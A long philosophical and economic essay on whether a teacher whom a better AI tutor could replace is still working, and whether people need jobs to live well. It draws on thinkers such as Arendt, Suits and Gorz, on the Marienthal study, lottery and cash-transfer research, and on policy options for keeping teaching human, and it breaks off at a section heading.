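A teacher who takes a post for very little pay because she enjoys it is close to having a hobby. In the imagined country she doesn't need the salary, and her pupils could learn from a machine that teaches better than she does. Someone might say that she is no longer working, only playing school. The usual definitions of work conflict even in simpler cases, so it helps to start with a man who grows beans for his own table, a volunteer who coaches a children's football team, and a professional chess player.

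### Four definitions and four hard cases

The simplest definition of work is whatever people do for pay. By that definition, a paid chess player works and an unpaid coach doesn't, though the coach probably does more for other people. A nursery worker would not be working when she bathed her own son at home. In *Work and Non-Work*, Lindman (2015) objects to the related habit of reducing the importance of work to that of "having a job", whatever the job consists of. If a state paid half its citizens to dig holes and the other half to fill them in, everyone would have a job, but the jobs would accomplish nothing. Pay is therefore a poor test of whether an activity is work, even though it tells us whether the activity is a job.

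Another definition of work is effort that makes something useful to other people. The coach and the nursery worker at bath time both count, and so does the gardener if he gives away some of his beans. This is closer to how people talk, but "useful" has two meanings. Suppose a crew digs a canal with spoons while an excavator stands idle nearby. The town will use the canal, so their effort is useful in one sense. But it doesn't help the town, which would have had the canal sooner if they had stayed at home. Nobody would deny that the crew is working, even though the town doesn't need them to dig.

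Schoolwork doesn't fit this definition. A ten-year-old's essay about volcanoes is no use to anyone else, yet everyone calls it work because writing it teaches her something. *When the Work Stops Making the Worker* (Downes, 2026) quotes Carlo Iacono, who thinks that academic labour will also have to mean "work done for the sake of the person it makes". He was responding to a physicist who said that a machine had redone his doctoral year in ten hours and found his errors. Downes concludes that we will have to pay people to learn. Valuing work for what it does for the worker makes sense for students but less sense for teachers, because a class held for the sake of the teacher's development uses the children for the teacher's benefit.

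In *The Human Condition* (1958), Hannah Arendt made a different division, between labour, work and action. Labour keeps life going, and it never ends because people use up its products almost at once. Work makes lasting things, such as tables, houses and poems. Action is what people do and say among themselves, showing who they are and beginning things nobody could have predicted. She classed farming as labour because a field goes wild as soon as people stop tilling it. Feeding and washing a baby are plainly labour too.

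Teaching seems to include labour, work and action. Going through the times tables every September is rather like labour, writing a good textbook is work, and a teacher who answers a fifteen-year-old's angry question about the filthy river is acting. If so, machines could take over the labour and much of the work, but not the action, which needs someone to reveal who she is. Arendt also thought that modern societies judge every activity by whether it earns a living and treat the rest as hobbies. She feared that automation would leave "a society of laborers without labor". On her view, calling the unneeded teacher a hobbyist reflects this habit of thought rather than anything about teaching.

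The French social philosopher André Gorz argued in *Critique of Economic Reason* (1988) that work in the modern sense is an activity that other people want, recognise as useful and pay for. Economic reason, which means getting the most output from the least time, suits making cars, but Gorz thought teaching and care should not follow it. A doctor who sees more patients an hour may be a worse doctor, and what a good teacher does for a child can't be counted. Teachers still need an income, but Gorz thought earning it shouldn't be the aim of their work.

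On this view, the fact that a machine could do the job faster is no argument against a human teacher. But the machine in the imagined school also does more for the children's reading, and Gorz's argument against hurrying gives no reason to refuse that. He was also suspicious of jobs in which the well-off pay others to do what they could do for themselves, which he saw as a return to domestic service. He would have worried about an economy in which only rich families hired human tutors.

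| | Paid activity | Effort useful to others | Arendt | Gorz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby gardener | No | Only if others eat or enjoy the results | Labour | An activity chosen for its own sake |
| Volunteer coach | No | Yes | Mostly action | Freely given time |
| Chess professional | Yes | Yes, if entertainment counts | A performance, closest to action | Work, since an audience pays |
| Replaceable teacher | Yes, if the board pays | The children learn from her, but would learn more without her | Some of each | Paid, but should not follow economic reason |

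### Whether the teacher is playing a game

The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Cordasco and Véliz (2025), in *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, break his account into three parts. A game has a goal, such as getting a ball into a hole. It has rules that may forbid the most efficient way of reaching the goal, such as dropping the ball in by hand. And the players accept the rules because the rules make the game possible. Human teaching could fit this description. The goal is for a child to learn to read, the rule is that no machine may teach the child, and the teacher accepts the rule because she couldn't be a teacher without it.

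In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Suits imagines a Utopia where machines supply whatever people wish for. A man named John Striver gets bored and starts building houses. Since anyone can have a house by asking, his carpentry is a game. So is science, because the computers already hold all the answers. Suits thought a life of games was the ideal, but his Grasshopper foresees that most people would find it worthless once they realized they were playing games, because they need to believe they are doing something useful.

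Players react differently to better machines. Most chess professionals carried on after computers overtook them. Lee Sedol, the South Korean Go champion who lost four games out of five to the program AlphaGo in 2016, retired three years later and said he could no longer enjoy the game, though he could have gone on playing other people as before. Cordasco and Véliz, who think games can replace much of what people get from work, write that games for the sake of games are meaningful and jobs for the sake of jobs are not. They are probably right about golf, where no one is worse off if the ball takes longer to reach the hole, but teaching also affects a child, who has an interest in learning to read.

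One reply to the puzzle is that a teacher is a player in Suits's sense only if she accepts the ban on machines because she wants the activity it makes possible. A teacher who would send a struggling reader to the machine if she thought it would help him isn't playing. She may be wrong about how much good her lessons do, but she is trying to help him by the best means she knows. A teacher who would keep him in her class anyway, because she loves teaching him, is much closer to the golfer.

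A stronger reply is that the human being is part of the good. Wedding guests could listen to a better speech than the best man's, but they came to hear his, so his effort is necessary. If a boy needs someone to be pleased with his poem, only a person can meet that need, at least until someone builds a conscious machine. But this reply could be used to justify any work, since the diggers with the spoons could claim that the town needed a hand-dug canal. It works only if somebody other than the diggers wants the canal dug by hand, and for a school that should include the children, or at least the adults they will become. The reply clearly justifies having a person respond to the poem, but it doesn't settle whether practice in fractions needs a person.

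The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre offers a different defence in *After Virtue* (1981). He defines a practice as a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence and with goods that only participants can gain. He imagines offering a seven-year-old sweets to play chess. As long as she plays only for the sweets, she has every reason to cheat. If she comes to want the goods of chess, such as a kind of analytical skill and imagination, she defeats only herself by cheating. She can still gain these goods when a computer plays better than she does. MacIntyre counts farming as a practice but not planting turnips, so the gardener's work may count as one if he takes the whole craft seriously.

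If teaching is a practice, its internal goods remain even when a machine can teach better, but they go mainly to the teacher. MacIntyre later denied that teaching is a practice. In a published conversation with the philosopher Joseph Dunne, who disagreed, he described it as a set of skills that serve practices such as mathematics or music. This gives the teacher a better defence, because a mathematics teacher is then a mathematician bringing children into mathematics, and the children gain its internal goods too. But it doesn't show that children need a human teacher to enter a practice. Strong young chess players now do much of their training with computers, and they still join the chess world by playing people.

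Jan Kandiyali's reading of Marx makes the puzzle harder. *The Importance of Others* (2020) argues that, in Marx's ideal of production, people realise themselves by giving others what they need for their own self-realisation, so exercising a skill is not enough. In his 1844 notes on the economist James Mill, Marx imagines a producer who enjoys knowing that his product has met another person's need. The other person, in turn, feels that he is a necessary part of herself. Althorpe's *What is Meaningful Work?* similarly holds that meaningful work must be complex and must also involve people in its contribution to others.

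On these views, a teacher can't justify her work by how absorbing it is. Her pupils must need her, and they don't need her for anything the school tests. Kandiyali's reading of Marx leaves her one argument, that children need other people as part of their self-realisation. A girl who wants someone to take her argument seriously has this kind of need. So the teacher again depends on the reply that the human is part of the good.

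### How a machine nobody uses can change a job

The teachers discussed so far know that a machine has overtaken them. In *Replaceable but Employed*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) models how this knowledge could affect people whose jobs are safe. Besides pay, the workers in his model value producing a useful result, such as a child who can read, and knowing that the result depends on their own contribution. Research cited in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) supports the general idea. People find work meaningful when they believe it makes a real difference, which depends partly on recognition from others and on confidence that they can do it well.

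SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026) describes a model in which a worker judges her contribution against the "perceived fallback", the value she thinks would exist if she didn't do the task. For a teacher without a machine rival, the fallback is a worse teacher or no lesson. If she comes to believe that a machine could teach the class well, the fallback rises and her contribution seems smaller to her, though her pupils learn as much as before.

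A teacher could enjoy her work less just because she believes a machine can do it, even if her school never buys the machine or the machine doesn't work yet. She might read about *StudentBench*, in which AI tutors came close to matching human ones for a few cents a session, and enjoy teaching the same class less the next morning.

A small example shows the steps. It is simpler than Gans's model, and its figures are invented. Let *V* be the value of what the teacher produces in a year and *F* the fallback she believes in. Producing a unit of value is worth $1,000 to her, and each unit that depends on her is worth another $2,000. The meaning she gets from the job is then

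1,000 × *V* + 2,000 × (*V* − *F*)

She produces 10 units, each worth $5,000 to the school, and she will stay only if her salary and this meaning together are worth $60,000. A developer publicly demonstrates a machine that would produce 9 units.

| | Before the demonstration | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback she believes in | 4 units | 9 units |
| Meaning she gets from the job | $22,000 | $12,000 |
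| Salary needed to keep her | $38,000 | $48,000 |
| What the school gains by employing her | $12,000 | $2,000 |
| The most the school would pay for the machine | $33,000 | $43,000 |

The last row follows from the one above it. The machine's output is worth $45,000 to the school, which will pay up to that amount minus what it would gain by keeping the teacher. If the machine costs the developer $35,000 to supply, the school will pay enough to cover that only after the demonstration.

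Suppose the developer charges $40,000 and makes a profit of $5,000. The school gains $5,000, and the teacher finds something else worth $60,000 to her. Before the demonstration, the school gained $12,000 by employing her, so the three of them together are $2,000 worse off, even though the machine hasn't changed. Gans calls this a "meaning externality" because the developer profits from publicity that damages someone else's work and doesn't bear the damage.

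If the school kept the teacher and didn't raise her salary, she would bear the whole $10,000 loss herself. A machine that could produce 12 units would make things worse, because her contribution would be worth minus $4,000. She would know every day at work that she was in her pupils' way. SmarterArticles points out that, strangely, the most meaningful tasks can become the best ones to automate. People used to do them for less pay because they liked them, and the demonstration destroys that advantage.

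This is a problem for the school board, which hoped to fill its posts with people who like teaching enough to do it for very little. Those people would have the most to lose, and the board could not offer a raise to those who volunteered.

The evidence for the effect is thin so far. Gans relies partly on a 2024 study of twenty European countries by Milena Nikolova and colleagues. According to SmarterArticles, the study found that the use of robots rose by 389% on average between 2005 and 2020, which corresponded to a 3.5% loss of meaningfulness for the average worker. That is a small loss for such a large increase, and the study measured robots that firms had installed, whereas Gans's effect comes from machines that workers have only heard about. SmarterArticles also reports a survey of technology workers in which those who feared that AI would displace them were more likely to burn out,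 especially if they found their work very meaningful. But they may just have feared losing their income, and that fear would largely disappear in an economy without material need.

Gans counts the meaning as a benefit even if it depended on a belief that an honest demonstration would correct. A teacher might reasonably prefer to know the truth. She might also dispute the comparison. If her school has decided not to use machines and she stays home tomorrow, a supply teacher will take her class, so her true fallback is still 4 and she makes as much difference as ever. Whether that comforts her depends on why the school made its decision.

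### Occupations that stay human by decision

Cordasco and Véliz consider a society that keeps developing AI but chooses not to deploy it where it would threaten people's identity as workers. They ask whether people in the protected jobs could still draw self-esteem from them, which they define as pride in one's attainments or advantages. They discuss four sources of this pride, with an example of each.

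A janitor is proud that his wages support his family. The narrator of an Elena Ferrante novel becomes a writer largely to impress a childhood friend. Sherlock Holmes loves solving problems that few others can solve. A radiologist who wants fewer women to die of breast cancer is proud of serving a greater good.

Protection does little for most of them. The janitor knows that a basic income would feed his family even if he didn't work. The novelist's prestige fades if machines reliably write better novels. Holmes keeps the most, since he can still enjoy the puzzles and be proud of a skill that is rare among people, just as a mountaineer enjoys a climb though a helicopter could have taken her up. The radiologist is in the worst position, because if she cares about her patients as much as she says, she may feel obliged to campaign for the machine that would replace her.

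Cordasco and Véliz answer two objections. The first is that the janitor still cleans the building and earns his wage, so he has every right to be proud. They reply that he would know his job was a favour to him and could find this humiliating, however kindly people meant it. The second is that people are good at flattering themselves, and the radiologist will soon persuade herself that the machine's accuracy is exaggerated. They reply that self-esteem has value in itself only if it rests on true beliefs. They compare the protected worker to a person who, to feel needed, plugs into Robert Nozick's imaginary experience machine, which can simulate any life she likes.

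The reply about true beliefs is convincing, but whether the reply about favours works depends on why the job is protected. New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own petrol tanks since 1949, which keeps attendants employed to do what motorists in other states do for themselves. The original reason was fire safety. An attendant who believes in that reason can be proud of preventing fires, while one who thinks the law survives only to keep him employed has the janitor's problem, even though they do the same work under the same law.

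Cordasco and Véliz argue against jobs that a society keeps for the worker's sake. They accept that readers may prefer novels by people because people wrote them, in which case the novelist keeps her standing. They also doubt that anyone will stop raising children because of AI. A teacher whose only goal is reading scores ought to step aside, like the radiologist. But if the board keeps her because the children gain something from her that the scores don't measure, it isn't keeping her for her own sake. *What is Work For?* (2026) distinguishes among the meaning, belonging and status that people get from employment. A job kept for the worker's sake can still provide some of these, since the protected janitor would at least keep his workmates.

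Their own proposal is to look for self-esteem in games and in becoming excellent friends, relatives and citizens. This suits parents better than teachers, because a father who reads to his daughter is already trying to be an excellent relative. A teacher who wants to excel this way needs other people's children to agree to it. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, disputes the common reply that people can simply find the goods of work elsewhere.

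### The condition a replaceable teacher has to meet

If pay were enough to make an activity work, the teacher would be working as long as the board paid her, but so would people paid to dig holes and fill them in. She has a better claim if work is effort that makes something useful to others. She meets that definition in a weak sense whenever her pupils learn anything, as people who dig a canal do when the town uses it. The condition for anyone having a reason to ask her to teach is stricter, because the children must get something from her that they would go without if the machine replaced her.

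Her salary, her skill and her love of the job can't satisfy that condition, because it concerns only the children. She can satisfy it even if she is replaceable in every subject the school tests, and she may do so for only part of the day. Explaining fractions at nine o'clock to children who would follow the machine better is make-work, but she is working at ten, when a girl wants to argue with a grown-up about whether the punishment she got yesterday was fair.

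If no hour of her day met the condition, she could still teach people who asked her to, much as people sing in amateur choirs, and that could be a very good way to spend a life. But the board would have no reason to make children attend.

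## Whether people need work to live well

Suppose the board does close the teacher's class. She keeps her income, but thirty children no longer expect her at nine o'clock, she has no colleagues to eat lunch with, and she has little reason to get better at explaining fractions. Many people would say she is worse off, and that a whole country in her position would be too. Writers on this question usually use "work" to mean paid employment, so the claim is mainly about jobs.

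### The goods of work

In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, Gheaus and Herzog name four things that people get from jobs besides pay. Excellence means becoming good at something and producing good things. Contribution means doing something society needs, which a rubbish collector does at least as much as a surgeon. Community means doing things with people who treat one another more or less as equals. Recognition is the regard of others.

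A job can supply one of these without the rest. A lonely gravedigger knows that her work is necessary, but she has no workmates and nobody admires her digging. People who make cheap ornaments together may have excellent company and little else. With this list, the argument that people need work has four steps:

1. Jobs give people excellence, contribution, community and recognition.
2. People need these goods to live well.
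3. Nothing else could supply them as well as jobs do.
4. So a world without jobs would be worse for people, even if nobody were poor.

Gheaus and Herzog do not draw this conclusion. They think jobs matter so much because jobs take up so much time. Someone who works long hours and then looks after her children will probably get good at something in her job or not at all. They accept that a basic income or much shorter hours would greatly weaken the case for supplying these goods through jobs. In an economy without material need, then, they would have little reason to insist on employment.

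*Good Work* criticises their approach for giving too little weight to contribution. It argues that most people will want work, and the skills they develop through it, only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. If that is right, contribution would be the hardest good to replace. An amateur choir can give a former teacher skill, company and applause, but she will find it much harder to do something for other people if a machine can give them whatever they lack.

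### What teachers and childcare workers say about their jobs

Contribution is also the benefit of work that teaching provides best. In the OECD's 2018 survey of lower-secondary teachers, about nine in ten said the chance to influence children's development or contribute to society had mattered in their choice of career, though only 26% thought society valued their profession. *Socially Useless Jobs* (Robert Dur and Max van Lent, 2019) used surveys of 100,000 workers in 47 countries. About 8% thought their jobs were socially useless and another 17% had doubts, but hardly any teachers thought their jobs were useless.

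In late 2023 the Pew Research Center surveyed 2,531 American public-school teachers. Just over half often found the job fulfilling, but 77% found it frequently stressful, and 33% were highly satisfied with it overall, compared with 51% of all American workers. In an OECD survey of nursery and preschool staff in nine countries, large majorities were satisfied with their jobs, but far fewer were satisfied with their pay.

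If teachers didn't need to earn a living, low pay would matter less to them, and their belief that they make a difference to children would matter more. Joshua Gans's model suggests that a better machine could weaken that belief.

AI may also take the more enjoyable parts of a job first. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, 202 American workers rated tasks from occupations they knew well. They linked the tasks AI is likely to do or speed up with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the other tasks with emotional awareness and relationships. If schools follow this pattern, teachers would hand over lesson planning before comforting children, and some would miss the planning.

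### Danaher, Cholbi and Bostrom against the need for jobs

The philosopher John Danaher's *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) rejects the view that jobs are good for people on the whole. He objects to the system of employment, and doesn't claim that people who love their jobs are deluded. He argues that it makes sense for each person to take a job, but when everyone does, employers gain arbitrary power over their staff, jobs become less secure, and people spend their free time making themselves employable. He thinks technology makes this worse, partly because it helps employers watch their workers.

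This complaint is strong against jobs today but much weaker against jobs in the imagined country. An employee who could live well without her salary can quit if she is bullied. Most of the power that Danaher dislikes would disappear, and the remaining jobs might be fairly pleasant.

Danaher also thinks people could make better use of their time, but he argues that machines powerful enough to end drudgery would also take over science and the relief of suffering, which many people find more meaningful than their jobs. He proposes that people withdraw into a life of games and crafts, with plenty of time for family and friends. He uses Suits's definition of a game and adds that a game must be trivial, serving no higher purpose. The skills and friendships people develop in games would still be real. A furniture-maker with no customers could take as long as she liked over a joint, whereas a firm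 would make her hurry. Danaher even defends idleness, because an idle person is free of the demands of markets and bosses.

On Danaher's view, the teacher, like Cordasco and Véliz's radiologist, may have a duty to step aside for the better machine. But a game can't replace everything she would lose. It can give her skill, company and recognition, but by his definition it does little good for anyone except the players. If she wants part of her life to be about helping others, she has only her family and friends left to help.

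*Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* agrees with Danaher that automation will leave people with fewer achievements, but rejects games as the solution. It argues that life without wage work would lose some sources of meaning but could still be meaningful enough in other ways. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* doubts that games would stay interesting. Weightlifting might hardly be a sport if a computer could predict from someone's genes and training exactly how much she would ever lift. This seems too gloomy, since thousands of people run marathons already knowing roughly when they will finish.

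In *The Desire For Work As An Adaptive Preference* (2018), Michael Cholbi challenges the evidence that people need jobs. An adaptive preference is one that people form under unjust conditions because the alternatives have become unthinkable to them. For example, women in a society that bars them from universities may say they have no wish to study. Cholbi thinks the desire to work is similar, because few people can live decently without a job and their neighbours look down on anyone who doesn't want one.

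Cholbi sees a further sign of this in people liking their jobs as a whole more than they like the parts. In a 2008 American survey, 51% were satisfied with their jobs overall, but fewer than half were very satisfied with any of six aspects, including hours, income and training. The comparison is weak, because "very satisfied" is a stricter standard than "satisfied". The six aspects also left out skill, companionship and usefulness, which may be what people liked. Cholbi argues much more convincingly that hardly any adults have lived in a place where people could afford not to work and were still respected, so their wish to work could be a need or a habit. He wants governments to let people get used to the change slowly, for example through shorter weeks and earlier retirement.

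In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom offers children and pensioners as counterexamples, since they have no jobs and nobody regards this as a failure. A defender of work can reply that children spend much of their time preparing for adult life, and that pensioners keep some of the standing they earned earlier, as a retired teacher does among her neighbours. Neither group shows what life is like for a forty-year-old who has never had a job.

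According to Hammerton, Bostrom thinks societies without work would need a leisure culture that taught people to enjoy art, nature, sport, games and conversation. Keynes worried about the lack of one, writing that "we have been trained too long to strive and not to enjoy" (quoted in The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*). If they are right, teachers would still have plenty to teach after jobs ended.

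### Deranty's defence of work

Jean-Philippe Deranty, a philosopher at Macquarie University, thinks critics like these confuse work with the way employers organise it. In *Post-work Society as an Oxymoron* (2022) and *The Case for Work* (2024), he uses "work" more broadly than "a job", to include all the effort people make together to meet needs and get difficult things done.

Drawing on the French psychiatrist Christophe Dejours, Deranty argues that people develop by struggling with things that don't behave as expected, such as a piece of wood or a class of nine-year-olds. By working together, they learn to settle disagreements with people they didn't choose. He concludes that no society could do without work, and that bad jobs are a reason to reorganise it.

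People can find the struggle in climbing a mountain or learning the violin, so this part of Deranty's case doesn't require work. Games are worse at teaching people to get on with others they didn't choose, because players who can't stand each other usually find another club. An economy in which machines met every need would disprove his claim that no society could do without work. Looking after children might then be the best remaining example of work in his sense. A baby's needs can't wait, she often does the opposite of what her parents expect, and they have to cooperate with each other's relatives to raise her. But childcare would remain an example only as long as parents chose not to leave it to machines.

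### What happened when the mill closed

The strongest evidence that people need jobs comes from people who lose them. The Austrian village of Marienthal depended on a flax mill that closed at the start of the Great Depression. By 1932, three-quarters of the village's families had nobody in work, according to Susskind (2023), in *Work and meaning in the age of AI*. A team led by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village during the winter of 1931–32. They asked villagers to record how they spent their days and timed how fast people walked down the street.

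The villagers had far more free time than before but did less with it. Unemployed men walked slowly and stopped often. People left political parties and stopped going to cultural events. Library loans fell by about half in two years, even though the library had stopped charging for them.

Jahoda and her colleagues observed that the women, unlike the men, were unpaid rather than unemployed, because they still had homes and children to look after. Their days still had the structure that the men's had lost. Yet many wanted to go back to the mill, and not only for the wages. Childcare and housework kept them busy and needed, but didn't give them everything they had got from working at the mill.

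In the 1980s Jahoda turned these observations into a theory. She argued that, besides pay, a job gives people daily structure, contact with people outside the family, a share in a common purpose, status, and a reason to be active. Her list overlaps with Gheaus and Herzog's, but it leaves out excellence and adds structure and activity. She thought jobs supply these things so reliably because people have to turn up. An unemployed man can join a walking club, but he doesn't have to attend.

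In *The Need for Work* (2010), Karsten Paul and Bernad Batinic tested the theory on a representative sample of 998 Germans. Unemployed people had less of these benefits than people with jobs, including unskilled manual workers, and people who had less of them were more distressed. This correlation could partly run the other way, since distress can make it harder to keep a routine or see friends.

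The psychologist David Fryer objected that Jahoda had underestimated the effects of poverty, which stops people from planning or doing much. Families in Marienthal lived on relief payments worth a fraction of their old wages, and the authorities could stop the payments if someone took a little casual work. But Susskind reports that many later studies still find a substantial fall in wellbeing after allowing for lost income. He also warns that much of the research uses unrepresentative samples or reads too much into correlations.

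### Who stops working when they can afford to

Another way to find out whether people need jobs is to ask if they would keep working without needing the money. When Nancy Morse and Robert Weiss asked 401 employed American men this in the 1950s, 80% said they would. Their most common reason was to keep occupied, and few mentioned enjoying their particular job. In later American surveys, about seven in ten workers have also said they would keep working. But people mention work much less often when they aren't asked about it. In a survey of 17 rich countries cited by Susskind, 25% of adults mentioned their occupation when describing what gave their lives meaning.

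Lottery studies and cash trials show what people do when they receive money without working for it. David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) studied Swedish lottery players, and Mikhail Golosov and colleagues (2024) used tax records to study American winners. Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues (2024) ran a trial of unconditional payments in Texas and Illinois. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen ran a similar trial with German researchers, who published the results in 2025.

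| Study | Design | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish lotteries | Compared winners with similar players who won less or nothing | Yearly earnings fell by about 1% of the prize |
| American lotteries | Compared winners with people who won later | Each extra $100 of unearned income cut earnings by about $50 |
| American cash trial | 1,000 adults on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 received $50 | Recipients worked one to two hours a week less |
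| German cash trial | 122 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone received €1,200 a month for three years, and 1,580 received nothing | No clear change from about 40 hours a week |

In all four studies, people who received money mostly kept working, and those who worked less don't seem to have suffered. Many years later, Swedish winners of large prizes were slightly more satisfied with their lives than other players. Germans who received the payments were more satisfied and in better mental health than those who didn't, and they spent more time with friends. The Americans in the cash trial felt less stressed at first, but the benefit had faded by the second year.

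The conditions in these studies were far from an economy without material need. Most of the prizes were too small to live on for life, and someone who knows that her payments will stop in three years would be unwise to give up a career. The American lottery figure suggests that larger sums would reduce work more. If $100 always reduced earnings by $50, a person who earned $40,000 would stop working once she had $80,000 a year from elsewhere. The ratio is unreliable for sums that large, because the people who like their jobs best would probably be the last to leave.

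Research on people who won very large lottery prizes gives some support to this caution. Richard Arvey, Itzhak Harpaz and Hui Liao, whose research Cholbi cites as evidence that the desire to work is widespread, published a survey of 117 Ohio lottery winners in 2004. About 85% had kept working, though winners who had quit may have been less likely to answer a questionnaire about work. The winners also lived among people with jobs, so those who quit would have had few people to see on weekdays.

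### Retirement

Retirement is the closest most people come to living without needing to work. In *Retirement and Health Outcomes in a Meta-Analytical Framework*, Mattia Filomena and Matteo Picchio (2023) collected 275 estimates of how retirement affects health from 85 articles. Retirement improved health in 28% of the estimates, worsened it in 13%, and had no clear effect in the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people in general need jobs to stay well, at least in old age.

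Some people do seem to need the structure and activity that work provides. In *The Mortality Effects of Retirement* (2018), Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore found that deaths among American men rise by about 2% at 62, when they can first claim Social Security and many stop working. There was no clear rise among women. Fitzpatrick and Moore compared men just before and just after that birthday, so the rise can't simply be due to healthier men choosing to stay in work. They suspected that some men take up less healthy habits when they stop working. If so, Jahoda's point about structure and activity may apply more to men, as it did in Marienthal.

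### Why the unemployed may be a poor guide

Much of the misery of unemployment seems to come from being expected to have a job. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, followed Germans who went straight from unemployment into retirement. These people became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although their days hardly changed. People who retired from jobs were about as satisfied as before.

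Andrew Clark (2003) found in *Unemployment as a Social Norm* that unemployed people in Britain, especially men, were less unhappy when their partners or many people in their region were also out of work. If nobody were expected to work, the unhappiness that comes from being jobless while others have jobs might largely disappear.

The Austrian village of Marienthal is a reason for caution about assuming that people can live well without work. Most of the village was out of work, and people there grew apathetic together. However, they were also poor, they had expected to work all their lives, and most people elsewhere in Austria still had jobs. No study has separated the effect of being out of work from these other causes in a place where everyone was financially comfortable.

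Susskind concludes that the link between work and meaning depends on the time, the place, the person and the job. In ancient Thebes, a man could not hold office unless he had kept out of trade for ten years. People may find meaning in whatever fills most of their day, which for most adults is now a job. But the Theban example offers limited reassurance about life without work, because citizens who looked down on trade had politics and war to occupy them, and other people to do the work.

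Scripter accepts that the link is contingent but thinks this makes the loss of jobs worse for people who have already built their lives around them. A woman who has taught for thirty years has formed her friendships, skills and idea of herself through teaching. Bostrom's leisure culture might suit her granddaughter well but mean little to the teacher herself. Scripter also cites the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who trace part of the rise in American deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol to the loss of jobs and of the marriages and communities that went with them. The evidence on unemployment is therefore a better guide to the first generation without jobs than to later ones.

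### People who live without jobs

In a few groups, men don't need a job to be respected. Only a little over half of ultra-Orthodox Jewish men in Israel are employed. Many of the others study religious texts full time and rely on their wives' earnings and public support. Ultra-Orthodox Israelis are poorer than other Israelis on average but report being more satisfied with their lives. Study gives these men skill, company and recognition, and they believe that it benefits the whole Jewish people. Having to attend every morning also gives them the daily structure that Jahoda thought employment provides. This is good evidence that something other than a job can supply all these goods, but it works partly because the community shares a faith and expects its members to conform.

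In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, a 2026 essay in the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier expects relationships to replace jobs as the main source of identity. She worries about this, and thinks the usual result is conformity. She looks at three groups who didn't get their standing from work. One was the courtiers at Versailles, who spent their lives on intrigue. In his memoirs, the duke of Saint-Simon dwells on who was entitled to which emblem or hat.

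Her second example is a group of rich women in an American Midwestern city, whom the sociologist Susan Ostrander described in 1984. Most of them had no jobs and spent much of their time on charity boards, raising money from other rich people. About a third disliked this but felt obliged to do it. One told Ostrander, "It's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying."

The Italian Americans of Boston's West End had jobs, but the jobs were mostly dull and insecure, and people thought little about them. The sociologist Herbert Gans, who lived there in 1957 and 1958, found that life revolved around relatives and childhood friends, who met almost every evening to talk. Life there was warm, but the neighbours were suspicious of outsiders and might bully a boy for doing too well at school. They trusted leaders so little that they failed to organise when the city decided to demolish the area.

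Collier concludes that people can live without jobs but not without the respect of others. A job lets them earn that respect for what they do, even from people who don't know their families. She cites a 2025 analysis of thousands of life stories that elderly Americans told government interviewers in the 1930s. Work was as prominent in the stories as family and community, and people valued skill, recognition and pride in a job well done. Collier argues that when respect depends on belonging to a group, the group starts to police who belongs and how they behave.

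Her cases don't prove that a world without jobs would turn out the same way. The king at Versailles controlled offices and land, the women Ostrander studied were protecting their class's position, and the West Enders were poor and had good reason to distrust people in power. Nobody has been able to study a rich society in which people were equal and none had to work. Collier grants that modern societies would start from a saner place than Versailles did.

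She also draws on Adam Smith, who thought that markets had made friendship freer. People who could earn a living among strangers no longer needed allies and relatives to survive, so they could choose friends they liked. A secure income from the state would protect this freedom just as well as a wage does. But it wouldn't give anyone the respect of strangers, so that part of Collier's worry remains. The worry might even apply to the jobs that survived, because she expects that people would get hired through connections if employers paid mainly for human company.

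An article in the New Statesman (2019) raised the opposite fear, that a society without work would undermine people's relationships. Both could happen. People would lose the colleagues they see every day but did not choose, and would then ask more of their family and friends.

Children are in a similar position, because most of the people who love them do so for who they are. For many, a teacher is the first adult outside the family whose respect they can earn by doing something well. A clever boy in the West End whose friends mocked him for his marks would have needed such a teacher.

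## Ways to keep teaching human, and what each would cost

The clever boy in the West End had teachers because the law required him to attend school and taxpayers paid the staff. Nobody had to decide that he should meet an adult there, since only adults could teach him. A society with good machine tutors would have to make that decision and find someone to pay for it.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who gains most | How it can fail |
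|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it to the market | Parents | Families with money | Poor children get only machines |
| Reserve the job by law | Taxpayers, and pupils if machines teach better | Teachers already in post | A person signs for a course that software teaches |
| Guarantee some human hours | Taxpayers | Children who know few adults | The hours become a formality |
| Pay people to contribute | Taxpayers | Carers and volunteers | Officials have to judge what counts |
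| Share the teaching among many adults | Adults, with their time | Adults with something to pass on | Children meet a stream of strangers |

### Leaving it to parents

If governments did nothing, families who wanted a human teacher would hire one. At the prices in *StudentBench*, an hour of tutoring a day over a 180-day school year costs about $13 with a machine and $13,500 with a person. Paying for one child's human tutor would take about a sixth of a typical American household's income.

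In a market, parents who value human teaching can buy it, and nobody has to settle what it is for. In 1955 the economist Milton Friedman proposed a publicly funded version, in which the state gives each family a voucher and the family picks the school. With machine tutors, access to human teachers would depend largely on the size of the voucher. If it covered only a machine school, human teachers would go to families who could add their own money.

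Without such help, schools and colleges with tight budgets would probably turn to machines first for their weakest students. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, published by the American Association of University Professors, the Illinois librarian and union officer Troy Swanson warns that colleges short of money may replace the staff of remedial courses and very large ones. Drawing on evidence from a teachers' union, Farida Shaheed, the United Nations special rapporteur on the right to education, reported in 2024 that some of the trusts that run groups of state schools in England were similarly using AI to "rationalize the workforce" and making subject teachers cover several schools or teach remotely.

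Rich families can buy software and adult guides together at schools like Alpha, while poor children would probably get only the software. They would still gain something, because a good tutor for $13 a year is more than most children have ever had. But they are also the least likely to meet a physicist or a lawyer at home, so they would lose the most by not meeting one at school.

### Laws that require a human teacher

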